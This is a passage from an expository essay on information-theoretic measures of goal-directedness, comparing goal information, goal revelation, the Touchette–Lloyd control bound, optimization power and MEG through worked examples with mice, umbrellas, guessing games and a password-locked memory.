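The agent generally needed more goal information in the middle of the grid than near the walls. We can see why in Polani's open 11-by-11 grid if we vary the goal instead of the agent's position. By the same counting as before, an agent in the centre needs 1.17 bits about which cell is the goal, and an agent in a corner needs only 0.17. In the six-room grid, the need also peaked in front of doorways, where the agent had to choose a room. Van Dijk and colleagues suggest that an agent has reached a sub-goal when its actions start to depend on a new part of the goal.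 For example, a bee looking for food first has to choose a patch, and it only has to choose a flower once it gets there.

Using less goal information can mean using more sensory information. An agent could ignore its goal and tour every room until it came across the right cell, but it would have to keep checking where it was to follow the route. The researchers therefore put a price on both kinds of information:

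minimise (1 − α) I(G;A|S) + α I(S;A|G) − β E[U]

α sets the penalty on sensory information relative to that on goal information, and β again sets the importance of success. Policies that used more goal information generally also used more sensory information, but the trade-off between the two kinds of information varied with α.

Relevant goal information is useful because it measures how much a system has to adjust its behaviour when its goal changes. But it is zero for any system with only one goal, such as a bacterium that always seeks food, so it can't show how goal-directed that system is. The observer also has to supply the list of possible goals and how often the system has each one. Van Dijk and colleagues don't try to explain how an agent comes to have a goal, only how it decides what to do once it has one.

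### How much behaviour can disclose

An agent whose actions depend on its goal reveals that goal to anyone watching. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) calculate how much an observer can learn this way. They want to measure how much power people keep when AI systems act alongside them, so their model has a person with a goal and a robot that doesn't know that goal. Goal revelation is the mutual information between the person's goal and the whole series of states that follows.

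With N equally likely goals, goal revelation can't exceed log₂ N bits or the entropy of the behaviours those goals produce. If a hundred such goals lead to only two behaviours, an observer learns at most 1 bit about the goal, although identifying it would take about 6.6 bits.

An observer can fail to identify a goal because different goals may produce the same behaviour, which the researchers call aliasing, or because different behaviours may lead to the same visible results, which they call ambiguity. They simulated 50,000 random situations with five goals, eight actions and a single step, where identifying the goal would take 2.32 bits of information. On average, the observer learned 0.50 bits and missed 1.69 because of ambiguity and 0.14 because of aliasing.

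Seeing the person's actions as well as the results would remove the ambiguity, but not the aliasing. Likewise, "the mouse wants cheese" and "the mouse wants food" are aliases if cheese is the only food in the maze. More runs in the same maze wouldn't distinguish them, but adding a cracker on the other side might.

Goal revelation also doesn't show whether anyone gets what they want. In one example, a person has two possible goals and uses a system that delivers the right result 90% of the time. Otherwise it fails in a way that looks the same for both goals, so an observer learns 0.9 bits about the goal on average. If someone rewires the system so that each goal produces the other's result, the observer still learns 0.9 bits, but the person never succeeds. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that no amount of goal revelation guarantees success. A given success rate does, however, set a minimum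 for goal revelation. In this example, to succeed 90% of the time, the person must reveal at least 0.53 bits.

All these figures depend on the list of candidate goals and on how likely each one is beforehand. An observer who starts with the wrong list may become confident about a goal that the person doesn't have.

### Choosing the goal on other grounds

If the bits can't select the goal, we need another criterion, such as allowing only certain kinds of goal. MEG's version for unknown goals does this when it leaves out the system's own actions. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) excludes the goal that every outcome satisfies, on the grounds that a system indifferent between all outcomes has in effect no final goals.

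*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* excludes the goals at both ends of our range. Its rewards depend only on states, so they can't express "do exactly what this system does", and at least two states must have different rewards. This is why its formula gives the same number for every goal in the class, which means the number can't be used to tell which goal the agent has. The proof takes an environment where one policy is best and swaps the effects of the actions. This produces an equally likely environment where another policy is best, whether the agent tries to reach a particular state or avoid it.

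Restricting the class of goals to those about outcomes still leaves many to choose from when calculating the task minimum. For example, "reach the cheese" and "reach the side the cheese is on" are both goals about outcomes.

A complexity penalty such as Kosoy's relies less on a hand-picked list. It also avoids the explanation that the mouse hates cheese and always chooses badly, because a system gets credit only for achieving a goal well. But the penalty helps little with simple systems. "Go to the cheese" is a short description of everything the mouse does, so the goal of doing exactly that is about as short to describe as the goal of getting cheese.

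The simplest remedy is to state the goal alongside the figure. "Getting the cheese 80% of the time requires at least 0.28 bits" is true whatever the mouse wants, so people who disagree about its aims can still accept it. This seems the best option for the task minimum, as long as we don't treat the figure as evidence that the mouse has that goal.

To find that out, we have to change the circumstances. If we put the cheese at a ninth spot, "get the cheese" predicts that the mouse will go there. "Do exactly what this system does" predicts nothing, because it only lists what the mouse does when the cheese is at one of the first eight. This is a good reason to credit the mouse with wanting cheese, but it depends on predicting the mouse's behaviour, not on counting bits.

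## Whether the measures rank the same systems alike

We can measure how goal-directed a mouse is in seeking cheese by the information its success requires, by its effect on the outcome, or by how well the goal predicts its moves. The choice would hardly matter if all three measures ranked systems in the same order, as they often do in the simplest maze. When the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or right, a mouse that gets it 80% of the time scores above one that guesses and below one that never misses on all three measures.

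A theorem and an identity explain this agreement. The theorem limits how much a system can achieve with a given amount of information, and the identity splits a MEG score into information and habit. We can also use both to find systems that the measures rank differently.

### The most that a bit can buy

In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd treated control as a fall in entropy. A controller starts with something that could be in many states and tries to leave it in few. Let X be the state beforehand, A the controller's action and X′ the state afterwards. Touchette and Lloyd proved that

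ΔH ≤ ΔH(best blind) + I(X;A)

Here ΔH is H(X) − H(X′), the fall in entropy under the controller's policy, and I(X;A) is the information the controller's actions carry about the starting state. ΔH(best blind) is the largest fall any blind policy could achieve from any starting probabilities, including ones the controller never faces. The controller can therefore lower the entropy beyond this blind maximum by at most one bit for each bit of information.

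The proof in their later paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), starts by sorting the controller's runs into groups according to the action it took. Within a group the action is always the same, so the controller does exactly what a blind policy would do from those starting states. The blind maximum covers every set of starting probabilities, so the entropy within a group can't fall by more than that. Averaging over the groups gives

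H(X|A) − H(X′|A) ≤ ΔH(best blind)

Putting the groups back together never reduces the uncertainty about the final state, so H(X′) is at least H(X′|A). The inequality therefore still holds if we replace H(X′|A) with H(X′). Adding I(X;A), which is H(X) − H(X|A), to both sides gives the theorem.

Touchette and Lloyd illustrate it with a switch that starts at 0 or 1, and a controller that can either flip it or leave it alone. No blind policy lowers the entropy, because flipping the switch without knowing its position leaves the position just as uncertain. If both positions are equally likely, a controller that reads the switch correctly has 1 bit of information and can lower the entropy by 1 bit by always setting the switch to 0. If it misreads the switch 20% of the time, it has 0.28 bits of information and lowers the entropy by 0.28 bits.

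Acting on information can also make the switch's position less certain. Suppose the switch starts at 1 nine times in ten, so its entropy is only 0.47 bits. If the controller still misreads it 20% of the time and acts on every reading, the switch ends up in the wrong position 20% of the time. Its entropy rises to 0.72 bits, even though the controller has about 0.10 bits of information about where the switch started.

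The blind maximum can also be negative. In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow quickly, and every available action may make the state more uncertain. If even the best blind action adds half a bit of uncertainty per step, a controller must take in at least half a bit per step to keep the uncertainty from growing. Anything that stays on course in such a system must be gathering information, as supporters of the information measure would hope.

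### Guessing a five-digit string

*Proof Explained*, an essay on the theorem, works through a guessing game. A computer picks one of the 32 five-digit binary strings at random, and a player enters a string. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise it outputs the string it picked. The player aims to make the output as predictable as possible.

A player who sees nothing can do no better than always enter the same string, such as 11111. The output is then 00000 in two cases out of 32, when the computer picks 00000 and when it picks 11111. Each of the other 30 possible outputs has a probability of 1/32, so the entropy is

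(2/32) × 4 + (30/32) × 5 ≈ 4.94 bits

A player who sees some of the digits can copy those and fill in the rest with 1s.

| Digits seen | Chance of a match | Entropy of output (bits) | Fall in entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/32 | 4.94 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 2/32 | 4.85 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 4/32 | 4.64 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 8/32 | 4.11 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 16/32 | 2.83 | 2.17 |
| 5 | 32/32 | 0 | 5 |

Each digit gives the player 1 bit of information. Seeing one digit lowers the entropy by less than 0.1 bits, while going from four digits to five lowers it by 2.83 bits. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits the total fall in entropy, not the fall from each extra digit.

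To infer how much the player sees from the computer's output alone, we first need the blind maximum, which is 1 bit. A blind player achieves it if the computer picks only between 00000 and 11111, because entering 11111 then always produces 00000. If we see the entropy fall by 2.17 bits, we can subtract the blind maximum and infer that the player has at least 1.17 bits of information. This bound is correct but well below the 4 bits that the player in the table has.

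We can learn more by changing the conditions. If the computer picks only strings that end in 1, the entropy starts at 4 bits and the player who sees four digits is always right, so we can infer at least 3 bits. *Proof Explained* also describes a harsher game, in which a wrong guess produces a random string other than 00000. No blind player can lower the entropy in that game, whatever the starting probabilities. So if the player who sees four digits lowers it from 4 bits to 0, we can infer the full 4 bits.

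A fall in entropy doesn't always show that a system has information. Earplugs make what reaches the ear quieter and less varied without registering any sound. Noise-cancelling headphones achieve more by picking up the incoming sound and producing its inverse, so their output carries a lot of information about the incoming sound. The theorem allows for earplugs because their effect is part of the blind maximum.

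Having information also doesn't guarantee that entropy falls. A player could see all five digits and always enter the opposite string, such as 10011 when the computer has picked 01100. The two strings never match, so the output is as uncertain as the computer's choice. This player uses 5 bits of information and does slightly worse than one who enters 11111 without looking.

The player who enters the opposite string responds to the state but not to the rules of the game, meaning how the environment responds to each action. I(X;A) doesn't include information about those rules, so it can't distinguish this player from one who understands the game. *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) studies the information that a policy carries about such rules.

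### What a password unlocks

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, conjectured that one bit of observation can make possible at most one bit of optimization. Wentworth measured optimization as the highest goal revelation that any policy could achieve when the system's goal is random. This depends on how many outcomes the system can choose between, so a system that can produce any of eight outcomes on demand has 3 bits of optimization.

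The conjecture holds in a simple case. Suppose the outcome is 0 when the system's action matches a random binary digit, and 1 when it doesn't. If the system can't see the digit, both outcomes are equally likely whatever it does, so it has no influence over the outcome. If it can see the digit, it can choose the outcome, so 1 bit of observation gives it 1 bit of control.

But the conjecture is false in general. Suppose a channel can carry a million-bit message, but only if the sender also enters the correct 50-bit password, which is chosen at random. Otherwise the channel outputs only zeros. A sender who hasn't seen the password guesses it about once in 10¹⁵ attempts, so gets about a billionth of a bit through on average, while a sender who has seen it gets the whole message through. Observing 50 bits therefore adds about a million bits of control, or 20,000 for each bit observed.

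dr s (2023), in *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, concludes that the number is unlimited. We can see why by shortening the password to a single bit. A sender who guesses is right half the time and already gets about half a million bits through on average. Seeing the password adds the other half million, and a longer message would make the gain as large as we like.

Touchette and Lloyd's theorem concerns how far one policy narrows down the final state, whereas Wentworth's question concerns how many final states a system can choose between, so the two only seem to contradict each other. Their baselines also differ. In Wentworth's version the password is random for everybody, while Touchette and Lloyd's blind maximum includes situations in which the password is always the same.

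We can see the effect of the baseline in a memory that holds a million random bits and can be overwritten only by entering a password. Suppose a system knows the password and always writes the same pattern, which lowers the memory's entropy by a million bits. A blind system would almost certainly fail if the password were random, but if the password never changed, a blind system that always entered it would do just as well. The blind maximum is therefore at least a million bits, so we can't infer from the theorem that the successful system knows anything.

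The inequality is false if the blind policy is given the same random password, because 50 bits of information then lower the entropy by about a million bits more than the best blind policy does. Yet giving it the same password would seem fairer.

How much one bit is worth also depends on how we measure success. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) considers a loss that lies between 0 and some maximum, L. It proves that an observation containing I nats of information can lower the expected loss by at most

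L × √(I/2)

If we count a missed piece of cheese as a loss of 1, the 0.28 bits (0.19 nats) that the 80% mouse uses can raise its success rate by at most 31 percentage points above guessing. The mouse's rate is 30 points above guessing, so it gets nearly all the improvement that information allows. One full bit could add at most 59 points, and for the perfect mouse it adds 50. Above about 3 bits, the formula allows a rise of more than 100 points, so it no longer limits anything. The limit is also proportional to L, so the same bit can be worth a thousand times more to a system with a thousand times more at stake.

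If gains compound, one bit again buys at most one bit. *A Mathematical Theory of Value* (2026) proves that when a system reinvests what it gains, observing a signal can raise its rate of growth by at most the mutual information between the signal and the world. Suppose a gambler bets on the cheese's side at even odds and has a tip that is right 80% of the time. The best plan is to put 80% of the money on the side in the tip and 20% on the other. The money then grows by a factor of 1.6 when the tip is right and shrinks to 0.4 of its size when it is wrong. The average growth is

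0.8 log₂ 1.6 + 0.2 log₂ 0.4 ≈ 0.28 doublings per bet

This equals the number of bits in the tip. Information and success therefore match exactly for a gambler's rate of growth, but not for ordinary success rates or for the number of outcomes a system can choose between.

### Steering towards a goal

A fall in entropy shows that the result has become more certain, but not that anyone wanted it. Suppose rain and dry weather are equally likely, and a person succeeds by going out with an umbrella when it rains or without one when it is dry. They can also stay at home, which counts as a failure. A person who succeeds 99% of the time turns 1 bit of uncertainty about the weather into 0.08 bits of uncertainty about whether they succeed, a fall of 0.92 bits.

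Someone who always stays at home never succeeds, so the result is certain and the entropy falls by the full bit. Staying at home is a blind policy, so the blind maximum is at least 1 bit, which is more than the person who goes out suitably equipped achieves. We therefore can't even use the Touchette–Lloyd theorem to infer that the person who goes out has looked at the weather.

Entropy is also the wrong measure for goals that call for variety. A good poker player varies between raising, calling and folding with the same hand, because opponents could exploit a fixed habit. Researchers have looked for versions of the theorem that don't depend on entropy. Delvenne and Sandberg extended it to a wider class of cost functions, according to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021).

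A 2026 theorem from a fellowship at Dovetail Research, which studies the foundations of agency, uses distance from a goal instead of entropy. The goal is a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes, and the loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between those probabilities and the ones the system achieves, averaged over starting states. If the goal is certain success and the system succeeds equally often in every state, the loss is −log₂ of its success rate. A 50% success rate gives a loss of 1 bit, 80% gives 0.32 bits, and 100% gives 0. Staying at home now has an infinite loss, so it no longer counts as a good blind policy.

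In outline, the theorem is

loss of best blind policy − loss of system ≤ I(X;A) + correction

The blind policy faces the same starting probabilities as the system, and a computer can find the best blind policy by repeatedly improving a first guess. The correction grows with the square root of the information and also depends on how far the system is from achieving its goal.

For a system that achieves its goal exactly, the correction disappears and the proof is short. We replace the system's policy with a blind one that takes each action as often overall as the original does. The average divergence between the two policies is I(X;A), and their results can't diverge more than that on average. Because the original policy's results match the goal, the blind policy's loss is at most I(X;A), and so is the loss of the best blind policy.

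The best blind policy for the umbrella is to toss a coin, which has a loss of 1 bit. Anyone who always makes the right choice about the umbrella must therefore have at least 1 bit of information about the weather. For the person who is right 99% of the time, the correction weakens the conclusion, but we can still infer that they have some information, which we couldn't infer from the older theorem.

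The theorem would be false without the correction, because it would rule out mice that can exist. For example, a mouse that gets the cheese 80% of the time may use only 0.28 bits of information, yet it reduces the loss by 0.68 bits, from 1 bit to 0.32.

### Information and prediction

MEG measures how much better a goal predicts a system's actions than chance does, which seems to have little to do with how much information the system uses. For a single decision, though, there is an exact relation. We begin by measuring how far a policy is from choosing uniformly among its |A| possible actions. Averaged over the states, the divergence is

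Σ p(s) Σ π(a|s) log [π(a|s) × |A|] = log|A| − H(A|S)

Because H(A|S) equals H(A) − I(S;A), we can rewrite this as

I(S;A) + log|A| − H(A)

The information I(S;A) comes from adjusting actions to the state. The rest, log|A| − H(A), measures habit, or how unevenly the system uses its actions overall. It is zero for a system that takes all its actions equally often and log|A| for one that always takes the same action.

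To get MEG, we also need to know how well the goal accounts for the policy. MacDermott and colleagues compare the system with a family of policies, each the most random one that achieves a given level of success. Let the misfit be the average divergence between the system's policy and the closest member of that family. Then

MEG = I(S;A) + [log|A| − H(A)] − misfit

The misfit is zero if the system's policy belongs to the family, as it does for the mouse that errs equally often on both sides. This mouse also has no habit when the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, so its MEG score and the information it uses are both 0.28 bits.

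The scores differ when the cheese is usually on one side. Suppose it is on the right 90% of the time. A mouse that always gets the cheese goes right 90% of the time, so the entropy of its moves, H(A), is 0.47 bits. The cheese's side determines each move, so all 0.47 bits are information about where the cheese is. But the mouse's MEG score is 1 bit, the maximum, because the goal predicts every move.

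Another mouse always goes right without looking. It uses no information, but it gets the cheese 90% of the time. The policy that best predicts its moves from the goal also succeeds 90% of the time, whichever side the cheese is on. The mouse's MEG score is therefore

1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.53 bits

The table gives the breakdown for these mice and for two from the maze where the cheese is equally likely to be on either side.

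| Mouse | Information used | Habit | Misfit | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even chances, errs 20% of the time on each side | 0.28 | 0 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Even chances, errs 40% of the time on the right only | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Cheese 90% on the right, always gets it | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0 | 1 |
| Cheese 90% on the right, always goes right | 0 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

MEG ranks the mouse that never looks above the two that look and sometimes make mistakes, but ranking by information puts it last. If someone moved all the cheese to the left, the mouse that never looks would get none, while the mouse with a 20% error rate would still get most of it. The ranking by information matches how well these two would cope with the change.

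Much of the difference comes from measuring MEG against chance. If we instead measured how much better the goal predicts a mouse's moves than the mouse's habits do, the habit term would drop out, leaving I(S;A) minus the misfit. The mouse that always gets the cheese would then score 0.47 bits. The mouse that always goes right would score −0.47, because its habit predicts its moves perfectly and the goal doesn't.

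A supporter of MEG could answer that habits often result from pursuing a goal. The mouse may go right every time because it has learned where the cheese usually is. As with the mice that press levers, we could tell a learned habit from an inborn one by measuring how much information the habit carries about the maze across many different mazes. A learned habit can therefore raise a system's score on the information measure, but only when we include the learning in what we measure.

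### The cases side by side

The next table gives the information used, the task minimum at the system's actual success rate, the average optimization power and MEG, all in bits. The information used and the task minimum are zero for any blind policy. For optimization power and MEG, the baseline is a system that chooses each possible action equally often. The goal in the string game is to output 00000, and the goal with the locked memory is to fill it with one particular pattern.

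| System | Information used | Task minimum | Optimization power | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cheese equally likely on either side** | | | | |
| Errs 20% of the time on each side | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| **Cheese on the right 90% of the time** | | | | |
| Always gets the cheese | 0.47 | 0.47 | 1 | 1 |
| Always goes right | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| **String game** | | | | |
| Sees all five digits | 5 | 4.80 | 4.02 | 4.84 |
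| Sees four digits | 4 | 1.53 | 2.14 | 1.55 |
| Always enters 11111 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Enters the opposite string | 5 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| **Umbrella** | | | | |
| Always suitably equipped | 1 | 1 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Always stays at home | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.58 |
| **Locked memory** | | | | |
| Knows the password | 50 | 50 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,050 |

Some of the disagreements disappear if we use the task minimum, which is the fewest bits a player needs to succeed as often, instead of the bits the player actually uses. The player who enters the opposite string uses 5 bits but scores almost zero on optimization power and MEG. Its task minimum is 0, because a player who always enters 00000 succeeds just as often without looking. The player who sees four digits uses 4 bits, but its task minimum is only 1.53. The task minimum, optimization power and MEG all rank the player who sees five digits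 first and the one who sees four second, well ahead of the other two.

The person who always stays at home scores 0.58 bits of MEG for failing consistently. This matters little, because MacDermott and colleagues suggest giving a minus sign to systems that do worse than chance, which would put this person last. Someone who always goes out suitably equipped scores higher on optimization power and MEG because choosing at random among the three options succeeds only a third of the time. Both scores include credit for not staying at home, which takes no information about the weather.

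The measures rank systems differently in the password example. Suppose another system must read a 60-bit code from a screen and type it in to get food. It scores 60 bits on every measure. That puts it above the system that knows the password by the task minimum, where that system needs only 50 bits, but far below it by optimization power, where that system scores a million.

The task minimum measures how much a system has to find out, while optimization power measures how much its action changes. The extra effect here comes from the memory behind the lock. Doubling that memory would double the optimization power, although the system would need no more information and might be no more determined to succeed. Optimization power therefore seems to overstate how goal-directed the system is, just as a higher offer for a house would overstate how much the richer of two equally eager buyers wants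 it.

MEG also gives the password holder about a million bits, but for a different reason. Of the 1,000,050 bits, 50 are information and the rest are habit, because the system writes the same pattern every time. The habit term also gives a positive score to the mouse that always goes right, and it would favour the robot that tilts its tray without sensing anything. A fixed sequence of five tilts, each in one of eight directions, contributes 15 bits of habit and no information.

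The most important difference between information and MEG is whether habit counts. Leaving it out seems correct for a mouse born to go right but wrong for the robot, since somebody planned its tilts to bring about a particular result. Neither measure can count the planned tilts and leave out the mouse's habit, because both calculations include only the fact that the system does the same thing every time.
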